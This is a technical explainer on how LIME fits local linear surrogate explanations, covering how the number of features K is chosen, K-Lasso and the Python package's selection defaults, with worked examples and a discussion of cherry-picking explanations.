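# LIME's local linear surrogates: how the number of features is fixed and what it does to fidelity

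## What does LIME do to explain one prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for text and image classifiers, and the public software also handles tables. LIME treats the model as a black box, so it only sends inputs and reads outputs. It fits a much smaller model, the surrogate, to imitate the black box around the input of interest, and the user reads the surrogate as the explanation. Below, f stands for the black box and g for the surrogate.

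A model can be a black box even when its owner publishes everything. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a person could read the code of a deep neural network and check every coefficient, but would still struggle to say how it reached a particular prediction because it has too many parameters.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The prediction alone gives her no reasons to check, but an explanation adds a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can use what she already knows about flu to judge these reasons and accept or reject the prediction.

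A list like this can also expose a model that predicts well for bad reasons. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because those patients had received the quickest treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. A good accuracy score on held-out data (examples that the developers keep back from training) would not reveal the problem, because those examples contain the same pattern. Explanations of a few predictions could have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

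### From one input to a list of weights

The black box may work on quantities that nobody can read, such as word embeddings (long vectors of numbers that represent words) or the colour values of single pixels. LIME therefore describes the input x a second time, as a list x′ of components that are either on (1) or off (0) and that a person can recognise. This list is the interpretable representation. It depends on the type of data:

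- **Text.** Each distinct word is a component. Switching it off deletes every occurrence of the word.
- **Images.** Each superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, is a component. Switching it off paints the patch over. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey; the software's default is the patch's own mean colour, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*.
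- **Tables.** Each column is a component. The software cuts a numerical column into value ranges, by default four that hold a quarter of the training data each. The component is on when a value falls in the same range as the value in the explained row. An explanation can then report that it matters that feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8, rather than just that feature 3 matters.

Every component is on in the input being explained. LIME then makes many altered copies of that input, called perturbed samples. For text, by default, it chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks that many words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For images, it turns each superpixel on or off with equal probability. For tables, it draws a value range for each column and then a value inside that range, so a copy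 with every component on can still differ from the original row. The LIME package's documentation gives a default of 5,000 samples for text and tables and 1,000 for images.

Each perturbed sample has two forms, the on/off list z′ and a real input z (a shortened text, a patched image, a redrawn row) that the black box can process. The black box's output f(z) becomes the sample's label. For a classifier, f(z) is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. The running time depends on how many samples the user requests and how fast the black box processes them. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes to explain an image prediction from Google's Inception network.

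Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* contains an example small enough to print. The input is a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", and the black box is a deep decision tree that gives it a 0.99 probability of being spam. These are five perturbed samples:

| Shortened text z | On/off list z′, in word order | f(z) | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 1011001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
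| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0111101 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 1001111 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 1011111 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0111001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The last column determines how much each sample counts in the fit. The surrogate only has to be right near the explained input, so nearby samples should count for more. Molnar keeps the arithmetic simple and uses the share of words that remain. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential proximity kernel:

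$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text (which measures the angle between two vectors) or Euclidean distance for images, and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance zero gets weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, more slowly when σ is larger. The software divides by 2σ² instead of σ², so the same σ gives a somewhat broader kernel than in the 2016 formula.

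Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for text, the weight the software's kernel gives a copy depends only on what fraction of the distinct words is missing, not which ones. At the default width, their formula gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy missing a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 to one missing half, and 0.02 to one missing nine tenths. The default for tables reduces weights far less, and a row that shares no value range with the explained row still gets a weight of about 0.41. There is no agreed way to choose the width, and changing it can flip the sign of a feature's coefficient in the surrogate.

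With samples, labels and proximities in hand, LIME fits the surrogate. Other readable models would do, but the usual one is linear:

$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_{d'} z'_{d'}$$

where d′ is the number of components. The fit is a weighted least-squares regression. (The software adds a small ridge penalty, a charge on large weights, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible because the samples far outnumber the words.) The weight w_j is the amount by which the surrogate's output rises when component j goes from off to on while the others stay as they are. The user sees the components with non-zero weights, at most K of them, as a bar chart or as highlighted words. Ribeiro and colleagues choose which components these are with a two-step procedure, K-Lasso. For images the software usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive weights.

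### The objective and the measure of fit

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole method as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \text{the } g \in G \text{ that minimises } \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

- ξ(x) is the explanation of the prediction for x, in other words the surrogate that wins.
- G is the family of models from which the surrogate may come, such as all linear models or all decision trees over the on/off components.
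- π_x is the proximity kernel, which defines what counts as near x.
- L(f, g, π_x) is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f near x.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of the surrogate. For a linear model it can be the number of non-zero weights, and for a decision tree the depth.

For linear surrogates they give Ω a blunt form. It is zero as long as g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite beyond that, so K acts as a hard cap. Their loss is the weighted squared error over the set Z of perturbed samples:

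$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the surrogate for Molnar's five samples may use only one word. With "channel!", the surrogate g = 0.17 + 0.82 × channel! matches all five labels, so the loss is zero. With "my", the best fit predicts 0.17 when the word is missing and 0.73 when it is present. The second sample contains "my" but has a spam probability of only 0.17, so the prediction for it is much too high, and the loss is about 0.33. A fit with K = 1 should therefore pick "channel!". Molnar's own run of LIME on this comment also gives "channel!" a large positive weight and the other words he lists a weight of zero.

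A loss of 0.33 means little on its own, because it grows with the number of samples and with how much the black box's output varies. Local R² removes both effects. It is the share of the kernel-weighted variance of the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2_{\text{local}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - \bar f\bigr)^2}, \qquad \bar f = \frac{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i) f(z_i)}{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)}$$

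The denominator is the loss of a surrogate with no features, which can only output the weighted average $\bar f$. On the five samples that loss is about 0.57, so a surrogate using only "my" has a local R² of roughly 0.42, and one using only "channel!" has a local R² of 1. The Python package returns an R² value called "score" with each explanation. The R version prints an "Explanation Fit" between 0 and 1. Gruber and Kopper's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* shows this output for a small dataset of flowers.

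If the black box gives the same output on every sample, the denominator is zero and local R² is undefined. Molnar's other comment, "PSY is a good guy", comes close to this case. No deletion changes the predicted class, and every word he lists gets a weight of zero.

These formulas measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box near the explained input. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this local match with a classifier whose boundary between two classes is a complicated curve. No straight line fits the whole curve, but a line can follow the short stretch next to the explained point. That line would be a bad description of the classifier as a whole, and it may leave out a feature that matters a great deal elsewhere.

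### What an explanation looks like

The best-known example from the 2016 work uses the 20 newsgroups dataset, a collection of online discussion posts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to use the words in a post to tell whether it was about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. When they explained one of its predictions, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned to use "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

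The explanation covered only one post, but a separate test supported the suspicion it raised. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups and ran the classifier on them. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained after they deleted many of the misleading words, scored lower than the first on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

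Anyone can also check the weights by deleting words and rerunning the black box. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) uses a six-word surrogate to explain a random forest on the same two newsgroups. The forest gives one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class. If the surrogate is faithful, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Ribeiro reports that the forest's output is close to that. This is decent evidence for those two words in that post, but it tests only one of the many altered copies that the surrogate is supposed to cover.

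### Short enough to read, close enough to be worth reading

A reader can easily take in six words. The black box could use the whole vocabulary of the newsgroups, and the surrogate could have included every word in the post. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Even a linear model can therefore be too complex to understand. How much complexity is acceptable depends on the audience. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a machine-learning practitioner may cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), whereas a layperson is probably better off with a few weighted features.

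The surrogate must also be faithful to the black box, which conflicts with keeping it readable. Only a complete description of the black box would be faithful in every respect, and the user couldn't read one. The spam comment doesn't show this conflict, because one word accounts for everything the black box does on those five samples. But if the predicted rating of a long review depends on thirty words, each of which changes the output slightly, a surrogate with six of them is easy to read but leaves out most of what moved the prediction. It may match the black box well with all thirty, but then the reader has to interpret thirty weights.

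Ribeiro and colleagues chose K, the number of features in an explanation, by hand. They allowed six words per explanation when they asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers, and ten when other workers picked out words to delete from the training data. They kept K the same for every input within an experiment and left the study of other values to future work.

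## How does LIME fit a surrogate with exactly K features?

The user sets K before LIME starts, but most of the procedure doesn't use it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the steps as Algorithm 1 of their paper:

1. Start with an empty set Z.
2. Make a perturbed sample and add its on/off list, label and proximity to Z as a triple (z′, f(z), π_x(z)).
3. Repeat step 2 until Z holds N triples, where N is the number of samples the user asked for.
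4. Run K-Lasso on Z, with the on/off lists as features and the black box's outputs as targets, and return the weights.

Only step 4 uses K, so someone comparing a five-word explanation with a ten-word one can fit both to the same Z without querying the black box again.

The surrogate in the 2016 paper has no constant term. The software adds one, w₀, and doesn't count it towards K. The examples below include w₀.

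### A black box small enough to solve exactly

Suppose the black box takes three on/off features and computes

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4z_1 + 0.2z_2 + 0.1z_3 + 0.2z_1z_2$$

The last term is an interaction, because it adds 0.2 only when z₁ and z₂ are both on. The explained input is x = (1, 1, 1), where f(x) = 1.0. Three features have only eight on/off combinations, so the fit can use each combination once, with equal weight. In binary order from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.09.

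With K = 1 there are three candidate surrogates, one for each feature. When all eight combinations count equally, the least-squares weight of a feature is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. This gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for z₁, 0.3 for z₂ and 0.1 for z₃. The mean squared errors of the three surrogates are 0.0275, 0.0675 and 0.0875, so z₁ is the best single feature. With K = 2 the best pair is z₁ and z₂, with an error of 0.005. The error is 0.025 for z₁ and z₃, and 0.065 for z₂ and z₃.

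| K | Best surrogate g | Mean squared error | R² | g(x), where f(x) = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 + 0.5z₁ | 0.0275 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1 + 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + 0.1z₃ | 0.0025 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The weight of z₁ is 0.5, although its coefficient in f is 0.4. Because z₂ is on in half of the inputs, switching z₁ on also adds an average of 0.1 from the 0.2 interaction. The weight of z₂ is 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the same reason.

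With K = 3 the surrogate uses every feature, but an error of 0.0025 remains because a linear surrogate cannot represent the interaction between z₁ and z₂. It gives z₁ the same weight whether z₂ is on or off. As a result, its output is 0.05 too low when z₁ and z₂ are both on or both off, and 0.05 too high when only one of them is on. Squaring 0.05 gives the remaining error of 0.0025.

### Why LIME cannot try every subset

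Solving the example for K = 1, 2 and 3 took seven small regressions, one for each non-empty subset of the three features. Each regression takes little compute, but real inputs usually have far too many subsets to try them all. A text with 100 distinct words has about 1.2 billion subsets of six words and about 17 trillion subsets of ten.

The cap on K also rules out the usual way to avoid such a search. Without the cap, the squared error is a smooth, convex function of the weights, so an algorithm can start anywhere and reach the best weights by steadily reducing the error. The cap excludes most combinations of weights. When K = 1, for example, the surrogates 0.5z₁ and 0.3z₂ are both allowed, but their midpoint, 0.25z₁ + 0.15z₂, has two non-zero weights and so breaks the cap. An algorithm therefore can't move gradually from one choice of features to another, and a choice that is better than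 similar ones may still not be the best.

Ribeiro and colleagues call the direct minimisation intractable and approximate it. Exact solvers for explanations with at most K features exist, but neither the 2016 paper nor the LIME package uses one.

### K-Lasso

K-Lasso first chooses the features and then fits their weights. For the choice it uses the Lasso, a regression that charges for the total size of the weights instead of counting how many are non-zero:

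$$\min_{w_0,\,w} \;\; \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty is convex, which makes the problem easy to solve, and it also produces weights of exactly zero. Moving a feature's weight slightly away from zero adds λ per unit of weight to the penalty. The move reduces the total of error and penalty only if the feature's covariance with the surrogate's remaining error is larger than λ in absolute value; otherwise the weight stays at zero and the feature is left out.

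When λ is very high, every weight is zero. As λ falls, features enter the model, usually one at a time. The weights at every value of λ make up the Lasso path. Molnar's chapter *LIME* describes retraining the Lasso with a slowly decreasing λ until the model contains K features. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a faster method, least angle regression, which Efron and colleagues published in 2004. The weights change linearly between the values of λ at which a feature enters or leaves, so the method only has to compute those values.

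In the three-feature example, the covariances of z₁, z₂ and z₃ with the black box's output are 0.125, 0.075 and 0.025. Because the features vary independently over the eight inputs, they enter at exactly those values of λ:

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z₁ is about to enter |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | z₂ is about to enter |
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | z₃ is about to enter |
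| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No penalty left |

A user who wants K = 2 can lower λ as far as 0.025. The Lasso has selected the right pair by then, but its weights are 0.4 and 0.2, while the best weights for that pair are 0.5 and 0.3. The penalty that keeps z₃ out also shrinks the weights of the selected features. With the Lasso's weights, the surrogate would output 0.80 at the explained input instead of 0.90, and its mean squared error would be 0.010, twice the error with the best weights. The distortion is worse for K = 1, where the Lasso weight is at most 0.2 before z₂ enters, compared with a least-squares weight of 0.5.

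K-Lasso therefore keeps the features the Lasso chose but discards their coefficients. It then fits a second regression on those K features, with the same proximity weights and no penalty. For K = 2, this recovers 0.1 + 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂.

In this example, the Lasso selects the same features as the exhaustive search for every K, but that isn't guaranteed. When features tend to be on or off together in the samples, one can enter the path early because it captures some of the effect of the others, so the K features the Lasso selects may not be the best K.

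### What the Python package does

The package contains K-Lasso's selection step but doesn't use it by default. The documentation of the LIME package lists several ways to choose the features, and the source code shows how each one works:

- **`lasso_path`** computes the Lasso path on the weighted samples. A feature can drop out again as λ falls, so a path may pass through K features more than once. The code starts at the end with the lowest penalty and walks back until it finds at most K non-zero weights.
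- **`forward_selection`** starts with no features. It tries adding each one in turn, fits a weighted least-squares regression each time, and keeps the feature that gives the highest R². It repeats this until it has K features.
- **`highest_weights`** fits one regression with all the features and a very small ridge penalty. It multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the explained input and keeps the K features with the largest results, ignoring the sign.
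- **`none`** keeps every feature and ignores K.
- **`auto`**, the default, uses forward selection if K is 6 or less and the largest weights if K is 7 or more.

The default K for text and tables is 10. With the default settings, LIME therefore keeps the ten features with the largest weights in a regression on all features, without using Lasso or forward selection. The documentation for the text, image and table explainers does not list `highest_weights` as an option, although `auto` uses it at the default K. A May 2025 listing of the *LIME* repository dates its latest change to July 2024.

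The documentation lists heavy computation as a drawback of forward selection when K is high. For a text with 100 distinct words, forward selection fits 585 regressions to find six features and 955 to find ten. This is far fewer than an exhaustive search would need, but picking the features with the largest weights takes only one regression.

Multiplying each weight by the feature's value in the explained input changes nothing for on/off features, because they are all on in that input. It matters for tables if the user turns off the division of columns into value ranges. The package then scales each column so that its training average is zero. A column with a large weight can be left out if the explained row has an average value there, because the product is then close to zero.

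### Where the shortcuts can go wrong

On the three-feature example, forward selection and the largest-weights rule both choose the same features as the exhaustive search, but either can fail to do so on other samples.

Forward selection is a greedy search: it never removes a feature once it has added it, so it can miss the best set of K features. Suppose a black box adds up three words with equal weights and ignores a fourth, but by chance the fourth word is present in exactly those samples that keep at least two of the three. If all eight combinations of the three words are equally common, the fourth word alone reaches an R² of 0.75, while each of the other three alone reaches only 0.33. Forward selection therefore picks the fourth word first. With K = 3, it can then add only two of the three real words, although those three together fit perfectly. A coincidence this strong is very unlikely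 in 5,000 random samples.

The largest-weights rule has a different weakness. It ranks the features by their weights in a surrogate that contains all of them, then fits a surrogate that contains only the top K. For text, these K features can fit the black box less well than another set of K would, because the presence of one word is correlated with the presence of the others. This correlation arises because LIME varies how many words it deletes, and copies with few deletions contain most of the words. If only three words in a long text matter, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.35, the rule with K = 1 keeps the word with −0.35. Copies that contain this word also tend to contain the two positive ones, which hide part of its effect. At the default kernel width, it accounts for roughly a third less of the black box's variance than either positive word would on its own, so forward selection would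 keep a positive word instead.

When a user raises K from 5 to 6 on the same samples, forward selection keeps the five features and adds one. At K = 7 the package switches to the other method and selects all the features again, so the list of seven may lack a feature that was in the list of six.

Both rules return K features whenever the input has at least K components, even if the black box uses fewer. If only one word affects the output and K is 3, the explanation lists that word and two others with weights at or near zero.

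### The ridge refit

After selecting the features, the package refits the weights on them, as K-Lasso does. It uses ridge regression with a penalty of 1 on the sum of the squared weights, whereas the 2016 paper uses plain least squares. Selecting `lasso_path` therefore doesn't quite reproduce the paper's procedure unless the user also supplies their own regression model for the refit. Microsoft's TensorWatch library contains a copy of the fitting function, `explain_instance_with_data()`, with the same refit.

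The effect of the ridge penalty depends on the samples' total proximity weight, because the penalty's strength stays at 1 while the squared error grows with every sample. If the eight inputs of the worked example were the whole set Z, the penalty would cut every weight by a third, and z₁ would get 0.33 instead of 0.5. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, z₁ would get 0.4996. For an image at the default settings, with 1,000 samples that have a proximity weight of about 0.5 each, the weights shrink by a little under 1%. The penalty can be ignored in these ordinary cases, but it pulls the weights towards zero, whatever the black box does, if the user asks for very few samples or sets the kernel so narrow that almost all of them have a proximity weight near zero.

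### Conflicting accounts of the defaults

Published descriptions of LIME don't always match the code. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) says K defaults to 6, but the default in the code is 10 for text and tables. The mix-up is understandable, because 6 is the highest K for which `auto` uses forward selection, and Ribeiro's blog post and one of the 2016 experiments used six-word explanations. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives K-Lasso as the last step of "the default LIME algorithm", which is right for the 2016 paper but not for the package's current default. The R version, which tidymodels distributes, also uses `auto` as its default selection method, but the user has to supply K.

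If researchers run the Python package with its default settings but describe the method as K-Lasso, their results come from the largest-weights rule followed by a ridge regression. Anyone who wants to reproduce them needs to know the selection method as well as K.

For images the default K is 100,000, which is more superpixels than any ordinary segmentation produces, so in practice the fit has no cap. Ribeiro and colleagues instead set K to 10 when they explained the Inception network's predictions. With the default, the package fits a weight for every superpixel, then picks five to highlight without refitting their weights. The R² it returns as the score therefore belongs to the surrogate with all the superpixels, and a high score doesn't mean that the five highlighted ones would reproduce the black box's outputs on their own.

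## Why does K have to be fixed before the fit?

The user has to supply K because of how Ribeiro and colleagues define complexity. Written as a formula, their hard cap on linear surrogates is

$$\Omega(g) = \infty \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\lVert w_g \rVert_0 > K\bigr]$$

where ‖w_g‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights in g. The indicator 𝟙[…] is 1 when that number exceeds K and 0 otherwise, and infinity times zero counts as zero.

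LIME's complexity penalty is infinite for surrogates with more than K features and zero for all others. If K is 2, a three-feature surrogate is ruled out even if its third feature would bring the loss down to zero, and the penalty is the same for one feature as for two. This penalty only sets a limit on the number of features, whereas a penalty usually sets how much error an extra feature must remove to be worth including. The minimisation therefore can't start until K has a value.

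Molnar draws the consequence in *LIME*: in practice LIME optimises only the loss, and the user has to determine the complexity.

### Why the loss cannot supply K

Take the best surrogate with K features and add any other component with a weight of zero. The outputs stay the same, so the loss does too, and the result is a permitted surrogate under a limit of K + 1. The best surrogate under the higher limit is therefore at least as good on the same samples. If L_K is the lowest loss with at most K features and d′ is the number of components, then

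$$L_0 \ge L_1 \ge L_2 \ge \dots \ge L_{d'}$$

*Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) gives the same ordering for least-squares regression in general. Minimising the loss alone therefore leads to the surrogate with every component, or K = 3 in the three-feature example.

The loss usually falls a little even when the new component is a word that the black box ignores. In any random set of samples, that word will correlate slightly with the remaining error, and the regression will fit that correlation. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, an irrelevant word lowers the remaining error by about 0.02% on average, so a user who looked only for a lower loss would still include it.

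Choosing the smallest surrogate that reaches the lowest loss would avoid having to fix K in advance, but only if the black box is exactly linear in a few components on the samples used. This is true of Molnar's five spam samples, where "channel!" alone brings the loss to zero. Larger surrogates can only equal that, so the rule gives K = 1. In the three-feature example, the interaction leaves some error at every K, so the same rule returns all three features.

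In practice, the loss can occasionally rise with K, because LIME doesn't find the best surrogate for each K. With K-Lasso, the selection for K + 1 may leave out features selected for K. In the earlier example of three real words and a coincidental fourth, the fourth word alone has an R² of 0.75, while two of the real words together have 0.67. A search that replaced the fourth word with two real ones would use more features and fit worse. The Python package can produce a similar rise between K = 6 and K = 7, where its default selection method changes. These rises come from a poor search, since the smaller set that fits better is still allowed at the higher K.

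A more serious objection is that the user could choose K by measuring the loss on fresh samples. That loss may be lowest at some intermediate K, because extra features can fit accidents of the first set that don't recur in the second. However, LIME can generate thousands of samples, and most black boxes always give the same output for the same input, so there is little overfitting to detect. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, an extra feature lowers the loss on fresh samples if it removes more than roughly one part in 5,000 of the remaining error. If thirty words in a long review each shift the predicted rating slightly, all thirty will probably meet that threshold.

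Fresh samples can show how many weights the data will support, but that is often more than people want to read. The number a person can take in varies from person to person, and the loss L(f, g, π_x) can't be used to determine it, because the loss depends only on the black box, the surrogate and the kernel.

### Replacing the limit with a price or a target

The obvious reply is to charge for each feature and let the fit decide how many are worth the price:

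$$\min_g \; \text{error}(g) + \lambda \, \lVert w_g \rVert_0$$

In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write the general aim of a surrogate in this form, where simplicity can be measured by sparsity, tree depth or the number of rules. The formula no longer contains K, but it requires a value for λ.

In the three-feature example, the first feature lowers the mean squared error by 0.0625, the second by 0.0225 and the third by 0.0025. With a penalty of λ per feature, a feature is included if it lowers the error by more than λ. So λ = 0.03 gives K = 1, λ = 0.01 gives K = 2 and λ = 0.001 gives K = 3. Any λ between 0.0025 and 0.0225 gives the same two-feature surrogate. In *On optimal solutions of the constrained $\ell_0$ regularization and its penalty problem*, Zhang and Li (2016) prove that, in general, when a penalty counts non-zero weights, the set of best solutions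 stays the same over a range of λ and then jumps. For this input, choosing λ = 0.01 is equivalent to choosing K = 2, but λ is harder to interpret.

Leaving λ out of the formula doesn't help, because that sets it to 1. The general LIME objective adds the complexity Ω to the loss, and the loss is a sum over samples. Suppose Ω were the number of features. With the eight inputs of the worked example, the total squared error is 0.72 with no features and 0.22 with one. Adding the first feature would reduce the error by 0.50 but raise the penalty by 1, so the best explanation would be empty. With 5,000 samples in the same proportions, the total error is 25 with two features and 12.5 with three. The third feature would then reduce the error by 12.5 and still raise the penalty by only 1, and the best explanation would have three features. The best K would therefore depend on the number of samples,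 even for the same black box.

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses small decision trees as surrogates and removes this dependence. It divides the loss by the total proximity weight, and the depth of the tree by the number of components, so that both lie between 0 and 1. Adding them would still require a judgement about how much error a level of depth is worth. The algorithm instead fits trees of increasing depth, starting at 1, and stops at the first one that reaches a fidelity target. The depth can therefore differ between inputs, but the user sets both the target and a maximum depth before the search begins.

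The same approach works with linear surrogates. In the three-feature example, a target of R² = 0.9 gives K = 2, and a target of 0.95 gives K = 3. In this example no linear surrogate reaches 0.98, so a user with that target also needs a rule for what to do when the search fails.

*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) defines LIME's Ω as a Lasso penalty instead. That also makes K an output, but one that depends on the strength of the penalty, which still has to be chosen.

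### Where the three forms come apart

For a single input, every per-feature penalty leads to some K (barring ties), and so does every fidelity target that a surrogate can reach. The reverse isn't always true. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* describes limiting the number of features and penalizing it as "connected but not equivalent".

With the black box that has three real words and one coincidental word, no per-feature penalty λ produces a surrogate with two features. The best surrogates with one, two and three features have R² values of 0.75, 0.78 and 1. The second feature adds only 0.03, but the third adds 0.22, because the three real words together fit perfectly. Any λ small enough to make the second feature worthwhile also makes the third worthwhile, so as λ falls, the fit jumps from one feature to three. Setting K = 2 does produce two features, and so does an R² target of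 0.76. This is an instance of a more general result from Zhang and Li. When a target allows some error, there may be no λ at which the usual penalised squared-error problem shares a solution with the target problem.

The three forms differ more visibly once there are several inputs to explain. Suppose that near a second input the black box's output is the sum of ten words, each worth 0.05, and that the words are on or off independently and equally often. Each word then accounts for a tenth of the variance. The table compares this input with the three-feature example under rules that agree on the first input:

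| Rule, set in advance | Three-feature example | Ten equal words |
|---|---|---|
| Limit: K = 2 | 2 features, R² = 0.94 | 2 features, R² = 0.20 |
| Price: each feature must add more than 0.05 to R² | 2 features, R² = 0.94 | 10 features, R² = 1.00 |
| Target: fewest features with R² of at least 0.9 | 2 features, R² = 0.94 | 9 features, R² = 0.90 |

A limit on the number of features keeps the explanation's length constant and lets its fidelity vary, while a fidelity target keeps the fidelity constant and lets the length vary. A penalty of λ per feature sets how much each added feature must reduce the error, so its result depends heavily on how the user measures error. With λ = 0.01 on the unscaled squared error, the ten-word input would get no features, since each word lowers that error by only about 0.0006.

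K doesn't have to be the same for every input. Ribeiro and colleagues say it could vary, or be as large as the user can handle. K also doesn't have to be chosen before sampling, since LIME uses it only in the last step. The mathematics does require a limit, a penalty or a target from outside the loss, but that doesn't determine whether the user should set it before or after seeing the explanations.

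### The case for committing early

If K isn't fixed before the fit, someone can look at several explanations and choose the one they prefer. Suppose the three-feature example describes a loan decision and z₃ is the applicant's sex. The lender can publish the two-feature explanation, which leaves sex out, or the three-feature one, which includes it. Their R² values are 0.94 and 0.97, so both look acceptable. If the lender publishes the two-feature explanation and states that K = 2, an auditor who reruns LIME with K = 2 will get the same explanation and find nothing wrong.

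Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for counterfactual explanations in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change to the input would have altered the decision, and there are often many to choose from. In one of their examples, a woman is refused a loan and the lender has five candidate explanations. The one that changes the fewest features changes her income and her gender. A lender that would rather not mention gender can look through the candidates and then say it ranks them by distance instead, which puts an explanation that changes income, employment and age first. Both criteria are standard, but the lender chose between them after seeing which explanation would come first under each.

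Hinns and colleagues also used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, to test how easily an auditor could catch this. The provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. The first ten explanations were consistent with the claim, but eight of the first hundred were worse by the stated criterion than an available alternative. An auditor with a small sample could easily have missed the manipulation, even with full access to the stated procedure. Hinns and colleagues conclude that reproducing a run cannot rule out that the provider tried other settings without disclosing them, and they call for constraints that apply before anyone generates an explanation.

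Their evidence applies only partly to K. Raising K mostly adds features to the end of the list, so a provider can use a small K to hide a weak feature but usually not the strongest one. A provider who commits to K can still try several random seeds and kernel widths. One who knows from earlier work that sex tends to rank third can also commit to K = 2 well in advance to hide it. Hinns and colleagues recommend shared standards for each field, which would take some of these choices away from the provider.

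Fixing K in advance helps even when nobody intends to mislead. A developer who keeps changing K until the explanation looks sensible may stop just before it shows something odd. Using the same K throughout also makes explanations easier to compare. If one post's explanation has three words and another's has fifteen, a count of how often "Posting" appears will partly reflect the lengths of the explanations.

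### The case against one K for every input

Using a single K for every input reduces fidelity most on the inputs that are hardest to explain. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* notes that the accuracy of LIME's linear fit varies from one local region to another. In the table above, K = 2 fits the first input well but leaves 80% of the variance unexplained for the second. Both charts show two bars, so a reader can't tell that one fit is much worse unless the charts also show local R². Yao and colleagues ask for local R² in their reporting checklist, along with the type of surrogate and how its size was controlled.

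Molnar calls the need to define complexity in advance "just a small complaint", because the user always has to set the compromise between fidelity and sparsity. This is a fair reason for requiring the user to choose some number, but a less convincing one for using the same K for every explanation, which can leave some of them badly incomplete.

A provider can protect against cherry-picking by committing, before the fit, to either a value of K or a rule for choosing it. A lender could announce that it will use the fewest features that reach a local R² of 0.9, up to a maximum of ten. For the two inputs in the table, this rule gives two and nine features, and the lender cannot change K after seeing the results. The explanations would differ in length and so be harder to compare, but that seems acceptable for explanations that go to customers or auditors. Developers debugging their own model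 have less reason to commit, and may learn from seeing which features appear as K grows. If they later show one of those explanations to somebody else, they should say which other values of K they tried.

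## What happens to the fit and to the weights as K grows?

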